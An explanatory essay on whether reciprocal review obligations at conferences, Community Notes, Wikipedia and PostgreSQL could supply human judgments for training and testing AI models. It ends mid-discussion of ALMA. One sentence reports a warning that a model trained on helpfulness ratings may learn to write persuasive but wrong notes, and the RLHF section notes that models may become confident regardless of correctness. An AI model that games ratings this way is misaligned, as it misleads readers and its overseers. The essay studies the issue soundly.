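# Reciprocal review obligations as a source of human feedback on AI outputs

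## What it means to owe a review, and why AI developers want more human judgments

A review obligation is a rule that a person must review other people's work in return for having their own considered. Academic conferences impose such rules on authors, a few open-source software projects on programmers, and one part of Wikipedia on its editors. The rules usually exist because most people would rather submit work than review it, so unreviewed work piles up when reviewing is voluntary.

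Developers of artificial intelligence also have a backlog of work to review. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write far faster than people can read, and developers need people's judgments of that writing to train the models and to find out how well they behave. A review obligation might supply some of those judgments. That depends on whether the rules already in use elsewhere produce enough reviews, whether those reviews are any good, and whether people can fake them.

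### How developers use human judgments

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it does not make its answers helpful or truthful. The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

People first look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers determine the probability that a person will prefer A to B:

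P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

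A modest number of human choices, including mistaken ones, can therefore shape a very large number of outputs. If raters tend to pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model will score confidence highly and the language model will become more confident, whether or not it is right.

As well as comparisons, a reward model can be trained on ratings, meaning scores or labels that a person gives to single items, and some websites already collect these in bulk. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using ratings from Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which volunteers write short notes adding context to posts and rate one another's notes. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a note, and would reward notes likely to appeal to people who usually disagree. They call this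 reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), and contrast it with ordinary RLHF, which often relies on simple comparisons by a small group of labellers. They warn that a model that learns to maximise helpfulness ratings may get very good at writing notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but wrong.

Developers also use human judgments to test and monitor models. A test set is a fixed collection of requests for which people have supplied or checked the right answers, or graded sample answers. Developers run each new model on it and compare results. A test set can be small, but it needs care, because an error in the answer key will count against every model that gets the question right. After release, people monitor the model by examining a sample of its outputs for faults that the tests missed. This continues for as long as the model is in use. "Oversight data" here means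 human judgments of AI outputs, whether used to train, test or monitor a system.

Careful judgments are scarce because AI has sped up writing much more than checking. A model can draft a legal memo in under a minute, but a lawyer may need an afternoon to confirm that each case in it exists and supports the point it is cited for. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems they like better, but rating a medical answer or a long computer program takes training, and a fluent wrong answer can take longer to refute than a clumsy one. Developers reduce the need for human raters by having other AI models do some of the rating, though they still need some expert time to check that those models judge as competent people would.

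Communities that review each other's work have begun to face the same pressure. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who chair the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describe rising concern about a mass of submissions that burden reviewers without advancing the field, and say that generative AI tools make the problem worse. X now lets AI systems write Community Notes but not rate them. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* describes a significant backlog of notes waiting for ratings. AI writers with no limit on their output could make that backlog much longer.

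Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, list this "rater overload" among the risks of their plan, but they would still leave the rating entirely to people. They think public trust in Community Notes depends more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. That would be a reason to use human raters even where an AI rater would be just as accurate, though their paper is a proposal and does not test the claim.

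### Obligation, gate and privilege

Academic conferences, Community Notes and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, all have well-documented schemes for getting people to review. Only the conferences and Community Notes have a rule that ties posting to reviewing, and their rules differ. People often assume that Stack Overflow has such a rule too.

| Arrangement | Rule | Main example | What a person who never reviews loses |
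|---|---|---|---|
| Review obligation | A person must review others' work in return for having their own considered | Reviewing quotas at conferences | Possibly, the consideration of their own paper |
| Review gate | A person must first review well enough before they may post | Community Notes | The chance to write notes |
| Earned reviewing privilege | Past contributions earn a person permission to review, with no duty to use it | Stack Overflow's review queues | Nothing |

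Each paper submitted to ICML 2026 must name a reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other submissions in return. The organisers may reject the papers of a reviewer who neglects this duty.

A gate requires reviews only before a contributor gains access. When Twitter, as X was then called, introduced one on Community Notes in 2022, new contributors started with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes once they had raised it to five by rating other people's notes reliably. The gate therefore sets a standard as well as a task. Contributors who have passed it can raise their score further by rating more notes, but they don't owe more ratings for each note they write. The gate requires no ratings from AI writers, which enter through a separate technical route, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

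On Stack Overflow, the order is reversed, and users post before they can review. They earn reputation points mainly from other users' votes on their questions and answers. The help page *access review queues*, from Stack Overflow's wider network Stack Exchange, gives 500 points as the threshold for the first review queues, and Meta Stack Exchange's *What are the review queues and how do they work* gives the same figure for the network's established sites. A newcomer with a first question therefore could not review in these queues. Stack Overflow does not require a review before a post or in return for one. When it added pop-up and email announcements for new reviewers, it explained that many users had been finding the queues by chance.

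Stack Overflow is still useful evidence about how to check reviewers' work. It cannot show what happens when people review because they have to.

An obligation to review also differs from paid rating and volunteering. A company that pays people to compare chatbot answers can hire for skill, write detailed instructions and dismiss careless raters, and the raters have no submissions of their own awaiting review. Volunteers choose what to review and when, and lose nothing by stopping. An obligation costs the organisers no wages and, unlike the other two, makes the supply of reviewers grow with the number of submissions. That supply may still fall short. If each submission needs three reviews and each submitter owes one, other people must do two thirds of the reviews. An obligation also recruits people because they submitted something, which doesn't mean they are good at judging.

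### Wikipedia and the price of a nomination

Wikipedia's "Did you know" section puts short facts from new or recently improved articles on the site's main page. After their first few nominations, editors who nominate an article for the section must review someone else's nomination in return. They call this nearly literal exchange "quid pro quo", or QPQ.

Wikipedia's "good article" process, in which an article earns a mark of quality by passing another editor's review, had no such requirement in June 2025, when participants debated a milder version on the talk page of *Good article nominations* (2025). Under the proposal, once more than 825 nominations were open, the main list could omit some from editors who had more than three good articles and had completed fewer than 0.95 reviews for each. An editor's oldest nomination would always stay on the list. The others would remain visible elsewhere,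 so nominations from editors who reviewed too little would have received less attention but would not have been refused.

Most of the early comments were hostile. David Eppstein, who reviews articles there, wanted to see every nomination so he could choose among them, and expected the hidden ones to stay in the backlog more or less permanently. Others objected that some editors lack the time, skill or English to review well. TheUzbek opposed the plan as too weak and wanted reviewing to be compulsory, accepting that fewer people would then nominate articles. Kusma, who supported the plan, warned that a strict rule might drive nominators to other parts of the site.

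TheUzbek and Kusma were describing the same effect but disagreed about whether it was a problem. A review obligation can shorten a queue either by adding reviews or by discouraging submissions, and a shrinking backlog alone doesn't show which has happened. An encyclopedia may not lose much when an editor holds back an article, but a system that needed many judgments would gain little from a rule that mostly drove people away.

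### PostgreSQL and the unenforced rule

PostgreSQL is a widely used free database whose developers include volunteers and company employees. Programmers propose changes to its code by submitting patches, which the project reviews during CommitFests, held several times a year. In January 2026, the PostgreSQL wiki's *Submitting a Patch* still listed "Mutual Review Offset Obligations", under which each person who submits a patch to a CommitFest should review at least one other, ideally of similar size. The wiki compares this to offsetting gas emissions. Reviewing a tiny patch does not make up for submitting thousands of lines. The community "can't promise you review and feedback of your own patches" if you do not take part.

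The developers' own records show that this review obligation is looser in practice than on paper. Riggs (2012), in *One patch, one review*, summed up the policy as "Peer Review, not Free Review" and compared how many patches each person had submitted and reviewed. Excluding seven apparent first-timers, 14 people had submitted more patches than they had reviewed and five had reviewed more than they had submitted, while 35 patches still needed a reviewer. Riggs had not yet signed up to review anything either.

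The next year the project tried publicity. *Name-and-shame to inspire patch reviews* (Willis, 2013) reports that the CommitFest's manager, Josh Berkus, sent the developers' mailing list the names of everyone who had not taken a patch to review. The 26 people listed, including idle committers (developers with authority to add code to the database), outnumbered those who were reviewing. Berkus had written to them privately a week earlier, with little result, and said that the project had never enforced the rule before. Some developers disliked the public list, but at least a handful of those on it then picked up a patch. This is weak evidence that shaming works, since nobody knows how many would have signed up late anyway, but it is better evidence that many people don't review when the rule has no consequences.

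The list also started an argument about quality. Mark Kirkwood, a contributor, described a patch that had stalled because its reviewer did not know that part of the code, until someone more experienced took over. Tom Lane, one of the project's senior developers, answered that people learn the code by reviewing it, so inexperienced reviewers were no problem. Lane's reply makes sense for a project that trains its own future experts and can accept a weak review as part of that training. It would reassure an AI developer less, because the developer needs the judgment itself to be right.

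The rule has remained only partly in force. Freund (2018), in *Documenting commitfest Rules*, described the whole process as he understood it but omitted the reviewing duty. Lane pointed out the omission, called the duty "a lot squishier than the other rules", and added that without it "nothing much happens." Freund agreed and wanted the project to push the duty harder. In May 2024 one developer recalled it as a "rule" from long ago, and another asked how anyone could tighten it without public shaming or withholding a commit. In the same exchange, Albe (2024) defended the rule but favoured a gentle incentive, with committers giving some preference to patches from people who review.

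Meanwhile the queue had grown. *Rethinking the PostgreSQL CommitFest model* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that the March 2024 CommitFest had 331 submissions, of which 132 were committed to PostgreSQL and 173 moved to the next round. Nine years earlier, the first CommitFest to use the current tracking software had 79 submissions and carried over 40. The share carried over was about half both times, but the number of submissions had more than quadrupled. Missing reviews are only part of the explanation. In the mailing-list debate Brockmeier describes, developers said that they were reluctant to reject hopeless patches and that some people listed patches just to get them tested automatically. Lane's diagnosis was "too many patch submissions, too few committers", and a review from an ordinary submitter cannot replace a committer's decision.

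The project's current software does not enforce the obligation to review either. Under the rules in PostgreSQL's *What is the Commitfest app?*, a patch moves automatically to the next round if somebody has emailed about it within the last 30 days, unless its automated tests have been failing for over three weeks. This step does not depend on whether the patch's author has reviewed anyone else's. Conference organisers have more power to enforce the obligation, because they can refuse to consider a paper until one of its authors agrees to review.

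## Whether authors who must review supply enough reviews

A review obligation supplies enough reviews if what authors owe adds up to at least what their papers need. The need, or demand, is the number of submissions multiplied by the number of reviews each one gets. Supply is the sum of what each author owes:

demand = submissions × reviews per paper

supply = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here r₁ is the number of reviews the first author owes, r₂ the number the second owes, and so on through all n authors. The number is zero for authors with no duty to review. When there are too few reviews, organisers have to find volunteers, give each paper fewer reviews or turn papers away.

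ACL Rolling Review (ARR) reviews papers for the main conferences in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Authors submit a paper to one of several reviewing cycles a year and later offer the reviewed paper to a conference. Under the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, each paper gets three reviews and one meta-review, in which a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the three reviews. ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* gives the editors' counts of papers and people for two cycles of 2026, and the rest of this table is calculated from those counts.

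| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviews needed | 31,554 | 51,261 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Meta-reviews per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

ARR had a review obligation in both cycles, but the number of reviewers still did not keep up with submissions. Each extra reviewer in May came with more than three extra submissions, which together needed almost ten reviews. A new author does not always add a reviewer, because ARR normally requires reviewers to have published in the field.

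An average of 4.8 reviews per reviewer is heavy but manageable, and is below the five or six papers that ICML aimed for in the same year. Area chairs were worse off, because their work grew by more than half while their number hardly changed. The average also reflects what most reviewers face only if editors can spread the work evenly, which ARR had been struggling to do for two years.

### How ARR changed its rule

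ACL Rolling Review (ARR) was describing a "reviewing crisis" by September 2026, when it announced its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). It had already tried one of the easier remedies. The *ARR Changelog* shows that it returned to three reviews per paper some time before April 2024 to reduce the load.

From April 2024, ACL Rolling Review required at least one author of each submission to volunteer to review in the same cycle. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) describes a "big lab" problem that remained, in which some large laboratories submitted many papers and nominated the same senior author on all of them. A lab with ten papers used thirty reviews but supplied only as many as one person could write.

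The editors spent three cycles trying to fix this. They asked prolific authors to review in proportion to their submissions, and let junior colleagues do some of the work under their supervision. Later they let labs nominate people who were not authors. The rules became complicated, and authors worried about desk rejection, in which organisers reject a paper regardless of its reviews. People in a large lab might not know about all of one another's submissions, so they could not easily work out how much reviewing the lab had to do.

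In May 2025 ACL Rolling Review (ARR) stopped asking labs to do this calculation and adopted a rule, copied from the computer vision conference CVPR, that any qualified author could be required to review. To qualify, an author needed two papers at the field's main conferences and at least one more in its wider archive or at a major AI venue. When the editors simulated the rule on an earlier cycle, the average load was about four reviews. Two months later ARR published a list of excuses it would not accept, including being a dean, being on sabbatical, changing jobs and being busy with work.

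The simulation was about right for January 2026, when the average was 3.7, but it could not account for the growth that followed. ARR received a little over 7,000 submissions in each of its big cycles of 2025 and more than twice as many in May 2026. The editors had to check authors' qualifications before they could calculate how many reviewers they had, and this took until several days after the submission deadline. They lowered the standard for reviewers and gave heavier loads to authors with several submissions.

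Many authors were upset, especially those who had used a form to request a low maximum reviewing load. The form applied only to volunteers, and ACL Rolling Review apologised for not making that clear. The editors refused to reduce anyone's load because they had nobody to take over the work, but they let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty. Authors could therefore submit less instead of reviewing more, but they had to choose after they had already prepared a paper.

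The editors' account of the cause changed over the summer. In June they described too many good-faith submissions, which they called a "luxury problem". In September ARR added that there had been cases of outright spam, and that 38 percent of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Those submissions, about 6,500 papers, needed 19,500 reviews. Without those papers, each reviewer would have had three reviews to write instead of 4.8. Some of these authors may have published work that ARR could not see, since it had let co-authors register with just an email address. It now requires full profiles with links to publications.

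Big labs and newcomers both strain the system. Big labs have plenty of people who could review, so a better rule can make them do it. Most newcomers aren't qualified to review, at least by the standard of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), and no rule about who owes reviews will change that within one cycle. ARR considered giving each newcomer one free submission but decided against it, because most authors on the unsupported papers had submitted only one paper.

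### The cap and the lottery

Since October 2026, ARR has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. A submission is guaranteed a review only if its authors name a "service contributor", a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer, area chair or more senior organiser. One person can be the service contributor for at most two submissions. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those not drawn. If a lab names the same person on ten papers, ARR picks two at random and puts the other eight in the lottery.

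The service contributor need not be an author, but must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a top conference. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has also ended its exemptions. A contributor who falls ill must find a qualified substitute, or ARR will desk-reject the submissions they support and any they co-wrote. Resubmitted papers also need a service contributor, because they take as much time to review as new ones.

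ARR's limits allow an estimate of how many papers the lottery could admit. Someone who supports two papers writes at most ten reviews, or sixteen meta-reviews if they are an area chair, so each supported paper brings up to five reviews or eight meta-reviews. If reviewers backed 83 of every 100 supported papers and area chairs backed the other 17, they could write 415 reviews and 136 meta-reviews. That is enough for 136 papers, which leaves 36 places for the lottery. If 38 percent of submissions still came without support, about 61 papers would compete for those places, and roughly three in five would get reviewed. This is the best case, because it assumes that everyone works at the maximum load, nobody drops out, and the reviewers' expertise matches the papers.

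The computational linguist Ehud Reiter predicted in July that the system would collapse without changes (Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*). The cap should prevent that, since ARR no longer promises more reviews than it can deliver. The cap may bring in more reviewers, as labs recruit colleagues to support their papers, or it may only turn papers away. The first cycle under the cap runs until 20 December 2026, according to ACL Rolling Review's calendar, and ARR had published no results from it by late November.

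### What authors owe at ICML and ICLR

In 2026, ICML asked for a reciprocal reviewer from each paper and required everyone with four or more papers to review, though it allowed exemptions from both duties. A nomination did not guarantee a review, because ICML planned to remove nominees who had not been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers. It did not plan to penalise papers for good-faith nominations.

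The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, has a more elaborate rule for 2027. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, set it out as follows:

- Each submission needs one qualified author who registers to write at least three reviews. An author qualifies with one accepted paper at any of 24 listed venues.
- A team with no qualified author owes no reviews but may submit only one paper.
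- Anyone who is an author of three or more papers must write six reviews.
- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers. The organisers desk-reject papers at random to bring people under the limit.
- An author who fails to review cannot see the reviews of their own work. If they have three or more papers, the organisers also desk-reject those.

An author who registers must therefore write three reviews if they have one or two papers, and six if they have three to twenty.

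Xing and Brian compared the number of reviews an author owes with the author's share of the reviews their papers receive. In the conference's previous cycle, papers had on average 5.682 authors and received 3.829 reviews. If a paper's authors share responsibility for its reviews equally, each accounts for 3.829 ÷ 5.682, or about 0.67 of a review per paper. An author's burden is the number of reviews they owe divided by the number they account for.

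| Papers by one author | Reviews owed | Reviews accounted for | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.35 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.02 | 2.97 |
| 9 | 6 | 6.07 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 6 | 13.48 | 0.45 |

A registered author with a single paper does more than four times their share of reviews, while someone with 20 papers does less than half of theirs. Xing and Brian predict that authors will respond by stopping at two papers or going well past three. Someone who has already accepted six reviews might as well submit everything they have. The prediction seems more doubtful for researchers with exactly three papers ready, because many would probably accept three more reviews to submit the third.

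Xing and Brian tested whether the rule would supply enough reviews by applying it to all 19,814 submissions from the previous cycle, which had 64,648 authors and received 75,859 reviews. The 9,268 authors with three or more papers would owe six reviews each, or 55,608 in total. Some papers would still have no registered author. Another 4,049 people could cover those by registering for three reviews each, which would add 12,147 reviews and bring the total to 67,755. If everyone who registers must be qualified, the total falls to 63,879, or 84.2 percent of the reviews the submissions received.

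Volunteers would have to supply the missing sixth, or papers would have to get fewer reviews. At ICLR, the average number of reviews per paper had already fallen from 4.0 to 3.8 between the last two cycles, because submissions rose by 70 percent and reviews by only 62 percent.

Under the rule, 81.4 percent of authors would not have to review. They are not necessarily shirking, because a paper with six authors needs only one of them to register. Dividing responsibility equally is also just a convention, and it treats the student who wrote the paper the same as a colleague who ran one experiment. Still, the figure suggests that the conference could call on many more people. About 42,000 of the authors were qualified, and fewer than two reviews from each would have covered all the reviews needed.

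ICLR's position differs from ARR's, where the whole pool of reviewers needed to write almost five reviews each. One reason is that ICLR requires reviewers to have one accepted paper, while ARR has required three. A conference can get many more reviews by lowering its standard for reviewers, but this helps only if the extra reviews are worth having.

Prolific authors also burden ICLR less than the "big lab" problem would suggest. The shortfall in reviews comes mainly from the large majority of authors, who are not required to review. As a group, authors with three or more papers would contribute about 24,000 more reviews than their share of submissions requires. The few with nine or more papers do fall short, but they cause less than 7 percent of the total deficit.

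### Why it pays to add a qualified co-author

ICLR limits teams without a qualified author to one paper, which protects the reviewer pool from people who submit a lot and cannot review. The limit also gives those teams a reason to add a qualified author. Suppose a researcher has five papers ready and has never published at a listed venue. Alone, they can submit only one, but with a qualified co-author they can submit all five. Even if sharing halves their credit for each paper, they get more credit in total from five papers than from one.

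Xing and Brian put this as an inequality. Let φ(1) be the credit a lead author gets for a paper written alone, φ(2) the credit they keep with one co-author, and M the number of papers they could submit with that co-author. Since an unqualified author may submit only one paper, adding the co-author pays if

M × φ(2) > φ(1)

When M is 20, ICLR's maximum, adding a second name is worthwhile unless the author loses at least 95 percent of the credit. Few people have 20 papers ready, though, and the incentive is weaker for those with fewer. Someone with two papers who loses half the credit gains nothing.

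A submission quota would not remove the incentive. In 2026, Nihar Shah proposed a "harmonic quota", under which a paper uses up less of an author's allowance the more co-authors it has. This is fairer to people who work in teams, and Shah designed it to resist padding, which means adding names to get round a limit. Xing and Brian argue that it cannot resist padding once a conference also requires a qualified author. If joint papers use up less of an author's allowance than solo ones, a pair can always submit at least as many papers as one qualified person working alone. To make padding worthless when a co-author halves the credit, the quota would have to limit the pair to two papers, which would also limit everyone working alone to two.

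When a team pads its author list with a qualified researcher who was not going to submit anything, the conference gains at least three reviews. But a senior researcher who already has three papers owes six reviews regardless, and can join 17 more papers without owing any more. Such researchers are also likely to have the most contacts among unqualified teams.

The incentive to pad author lists may not have much effect at first. In the previous cycle, about 65 percent of authors qualified, only 8.7 percent of submissions had no qualified author, and no one was the only qualified author on more than six papers. A stricter standard would make padding more tempting. If only earlier ICLR papers counted, the number of teams that could raise their limit by adding a name would grow from 5,558 to 12,068.

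ARR's new rule weakens the incentive to give authorship credit in exchange for reviewing, because a non-author can now support the paper. Each service contributor can support only two papers. Newcomers still have to know someone qualified who will take on several reviews for them, though ARR has proposed a scheme to match them with mentors.

### Why one lapse can sink many papers

If an author who must review for ICLR fails to do so, the organisers desk-reject all of that author's papers. Suppose an author with ten papers has a 5 percent chance of failing. The author and their coauthors would lose half a paper on average, the same as if ten different people were each responsible for one paper and each had a 5 percent chance of failing. But with ten reviewers there is a 40 percent chance of losing at least one paper and almost no chance of losing all ten, whereas with one reviewer there is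 a 5 percent chance of losing all ten and no chance of losing only some.

If an author has k papers and each reviewer fails with probability p, the expected loss is kp whether the papers depend on separate reviewers or a single one. The variance, which measures how widely the loss varies around that average, is kp(1 − p) with separate reviewers and k²p(1 − p) with a single one, so for ten papers a single reviewer makes it ten times as large.

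A severe penalty gives the reviewer a strong reason to do the work, but it punishes co-authors who have no control over whether the reviewer does it. They can't replace an unreliable colleague, because the author list is fixed by then. Xing and Brian counted 899 submissions in the previous cycle whose only qualified author had three or more papers. Teams that recruit a busy senior researcher to get past the one-paper limit would add to that number.

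ICLR's rule for 2026 was simpler but posed a similar problem. For each paper, the authors nominated one of themselves to review, and the organisers desk-rejected every paper whose nominee behaved irresponsibly. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) shows how to choose nominees if authors know how likely each coauthor is to behave irresponsibly.

If the group only wants to lose as few papers as possible on average, it should nominate each paper's most reliable author. The same person then tends to be nominated for many papers, all of which are lost if that person fails to meet the reviewing obligation. Song and colleagues therefore limited how many times a group may nominate each author. Under this limit, choosing the most reliable available author for one paper after another can leave a later paper with no one to nominate. Suppose each author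 can be nominated only once, Ana and Ben wrote the first paper, and Ana wrote the second alone. If the group nominates Ana for the first paper because she is more reliable than Ben, nobody is left for the second. The group should instead nominate Ben for the first paper and Ana for the second.

The solution is to consider all the papers at once. Song and colleagues showed that the problem is equivalent to shipping goods through a network at the lowest total cost, which fast methods can already solve. Each paper sends one unit to one of its authors, each author can receive a limited number of units, and the cost of a route is the author's chance of failing. Sometimes no assignment meets the limits, as when one person has written five papers alone but may be nominated only twice. For such cases, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty for each nomination above it.

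Their method needs probabilities that few research groups could estimate, and they did not test it on real nominations. It is more useful for explaining why authors behave as they do. When each paper is considered separately, the safest choice is to nominate the same senior author every time, as ARR's big labs did. A conference that wants more reviewers has to limit nominations itself, as ARR now does, or make the reviewing duty grow with the number of papers.

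### A proposed repair

Xing and Brian propose three changes to the ICLR rule. First, qualified authors would owe about 0.87 of a review for each paper they are on, rounded so that the total matches demand. Someone with one paper would owe about one review, and someone with 20 would owe about 18. Second, teams without a qualified author could submit as many papers as anyone else, so they would gain nothing by adding one. Third, an author's missed reviews would reduce the number of papers they could submit in the next cycle, instead of getting all their current papers rejected.

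They compared this with the present rule and two simpler ones on the same set of submissions.

| Rule | Reviews covered | Authors owing nothing | Burden with 1 paper | Burden with 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 84.2% | 81.4% | 4.45 | 0.45 |
| Three reviews from every qualified author | 166.5% | 34.9% | 4.45 | 0.22 |
| Equal share for every author, qualified or not | 137.2% | 0% | 1.48 | 1.04 |
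| Xing and Brian's proposal | 100% | 34.9% | 1.48 | 1.34 |

The proposal spreads the work much more evenly. Xing and Brian set the charge so that the supply of reviews exactly meets demand, and they do not claim that the proposal creates new capacity. Qualified authors would do around one and a half times their own share to make up for those who cannot review.

ARR's experience suggests a weakness in the proposal. Letting unqualified teams submit freely is manageable at ICLR, where they wrote fewer than one paper in ten. At ARR, 38 percent of papers came from authors with no available record, and the qualified authors objected to reviewing for them. If ICLR stopped limiting such teams to one paper each, their share might rise, and everyone else would have more reviews to write. The proposal could also reverse the incentive to pad author lists, since a team would owe fewer reviews if it left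 off a qualified colleague. Carrying unwritten reviews over to an author's next submission is gentler on co-authors than rejecting their papers, but it would hardly affect someone who doesn't plan to submit again.

The figures in the table come from people who submitted before the ICLR 2027 rule existed, and who therefore had no reason to add co-authors, hold back a third paper or avoid registering. Xing and Brian acknowledge that their figures measure the first effects of a rule, not what happens once people adapt. Their prediction about authors stopping at two papers can be checked when the conference's submissions become public.

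They regard the shortfall of about 16 percent as a minimum, because some authors will not do the reviews they owe and the organisers may not call on everyone who registers. But they also make two assumptions that raise the estimate, that nobody reviews more than the rule demands and that teams cover their papers with nearly the smallest possible number of registered authors. Real teams rarely coordinate that well, so more people would probably register. The true shortfall could therefore be larger or smaller than 16 percent.

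### Limiting papers without requiring reviews

Organisers can also reduce demand for reviews by limiting how many papers each person submits. ICLR's limit of 20 papers reduces it very little. In the previous cycle, 101 people were over that limit, one of them with 54 papers, and together they exceeded it by 721. Even if those were all different papers, removing them would have cut submissions by less than 4 percent. ARR has the same limit of 20 but allows only five papers as first author, which is more likely to affect people who write many papers themselves.

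The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, went much further in October 2026. It limited submissions to two a month and asks for no reviews in return (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*). A cap alone suits arXiv because its moderators screen papers but do not review them in depth. A conference with the same cap would still have to find three or four reviewers for every paper it received.

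## Whether required reviewers judge as well as volunteers

A review obligation can lower the quality of reviews by bringing in authors who would neither have volunteered nor been invited. It may also reduce effort, since someone who reviews only to protect their own paper has little reason to do more than the rule requires. These problems need different remedies, because training can help a student who has never written a review but won't do much for a professor who knows how to review and makes little effort.

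### How much reviewers disagree in any case

Competent and careful reviewers often disagree about a paper, so disagreement among required reviewers proves little without a baseline. The best one comes from Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment and compares it with the first, from 2014. In 2021 the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

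| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figures assume that each committee accepted the same share of papers but picked them at random. In 2021 that share was 22.7 percent, so random committees would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent, of the papers. The real committees disagreed less, but about half of the accepted papers would still have changed if the conference had run its reviewing again. They agreed least about the best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

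Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many papers could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that area chairs had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16 percent.

Annual submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the conference had to recruit thousands of new reviewers, but its decisions did not become noticeably less consistent. Although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change, the result is some evidence that a conference can greatly expand its reviewer pool without making its decisions much more random.

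### Reviewers drawn from the authors

In 2016 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, asked each submission's authors to name at least one of themselves who was willing to review. These nominees made up 1,176 of the conference's 3,242 reviewers, and 70 percent of them were PhD students. Nihar Shah and colleagues later compared their scores with those of invited reviewers. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the two groups gave similar scores and agreed with other reviewers about equally well, though the nominees were slightly harsher about clarity. The comparison left out the text of the reviews, and a reviewer can give a sensible score but write unhelpful comments.

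By 2020, NeurIPS area chairs were rating each review as exceeding, meeting or failing to meet expectations, according to the instructions that NeurIPS gave reviewers. Reviews by people recruited because they had submitted papers scored only marginally lower than those by invited reviewers. People who had never reviewed for a major machine-learning conference scored higher than those who had, perhaps because they put more work into their first reviews.

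Stelmakh and colleagues looked for reviewers with little or no record. Before ICML 2020, they advertised to machine learning students at five leading American universities and gave 187 of them one unpublished paper each to review; 134 sent in a review. The papers' authors and the research team judged the reviews, and the 52 students who wrote the best ones joined the conference's reviewer pool. ICML's area chairs then rated their reviews alongside everyone else's, without knowing which reviewers were in which group.

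| Group | Reviewers | Mean quality, from 1 to 3 | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices chosen by trial review | 52 | 2.26 | 4,759 |
| Reviewers invited by the organisers | 2,060 | 2.11 | 2,953 |
| Self-nominated reviewers with a record | 952 | 2.02 | 2,647 |

The novices were also more likely to submit on time, take part in discussions and revise their reviews after authors replied. But they had advantages that no conference could give to thousands of required reviewers. They reviewed three papers each, while other reviewers averaged 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their interests better. They could also ask a senior researcher for advice, and they knew they had been picked for an experiment.

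The trial review may be the most useful part of the study. ICLR and ACL Rolling Review decide who is qualified to review mainly by counting publications. Of the 134 students who completed the trial, 24 percent met ICML's publication standard for self-nominated reviewers, as did 23 percent of the 52 whom the judges picked without seeing their records. In this small group, publications did not predict who would write a good review. The students all came from strong research departments, so the same might not be true of a more varied group. Still, a conference that needs more reviewers might do better to test people than to count their papers.

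These comparisons suggest that authors and beginners can review about as well as the usual pool, but they deal almost entirely with who reviews rather than how much effort reviewers make. In 2016 authors named someone who was willing to review, and the ICML novices had competed for the job. NeurIPS warned in 2020 that the lowest-rated reviewers might not be invited again, but that gives little incentive to someone who never wanted to review.

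### Reviewing under threat of rejection

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, surveys the evidence on reviewers recruited through their own submissions and concludes that whether unselected readers review well enough "remains open". The closest thing to a direct test comes from astronomy, where required reviewers have replaced invited ones at one large telescope.

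The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), in Chile, receives about 1,700 proposals a year from astronomers who want observing time. Until 2019, panels of invited experts ranked them, and each panellist read about 100. Since 2021, each proposing team has had to name one of its members to rank ten other proposals and comment on them. If that person does not finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals.

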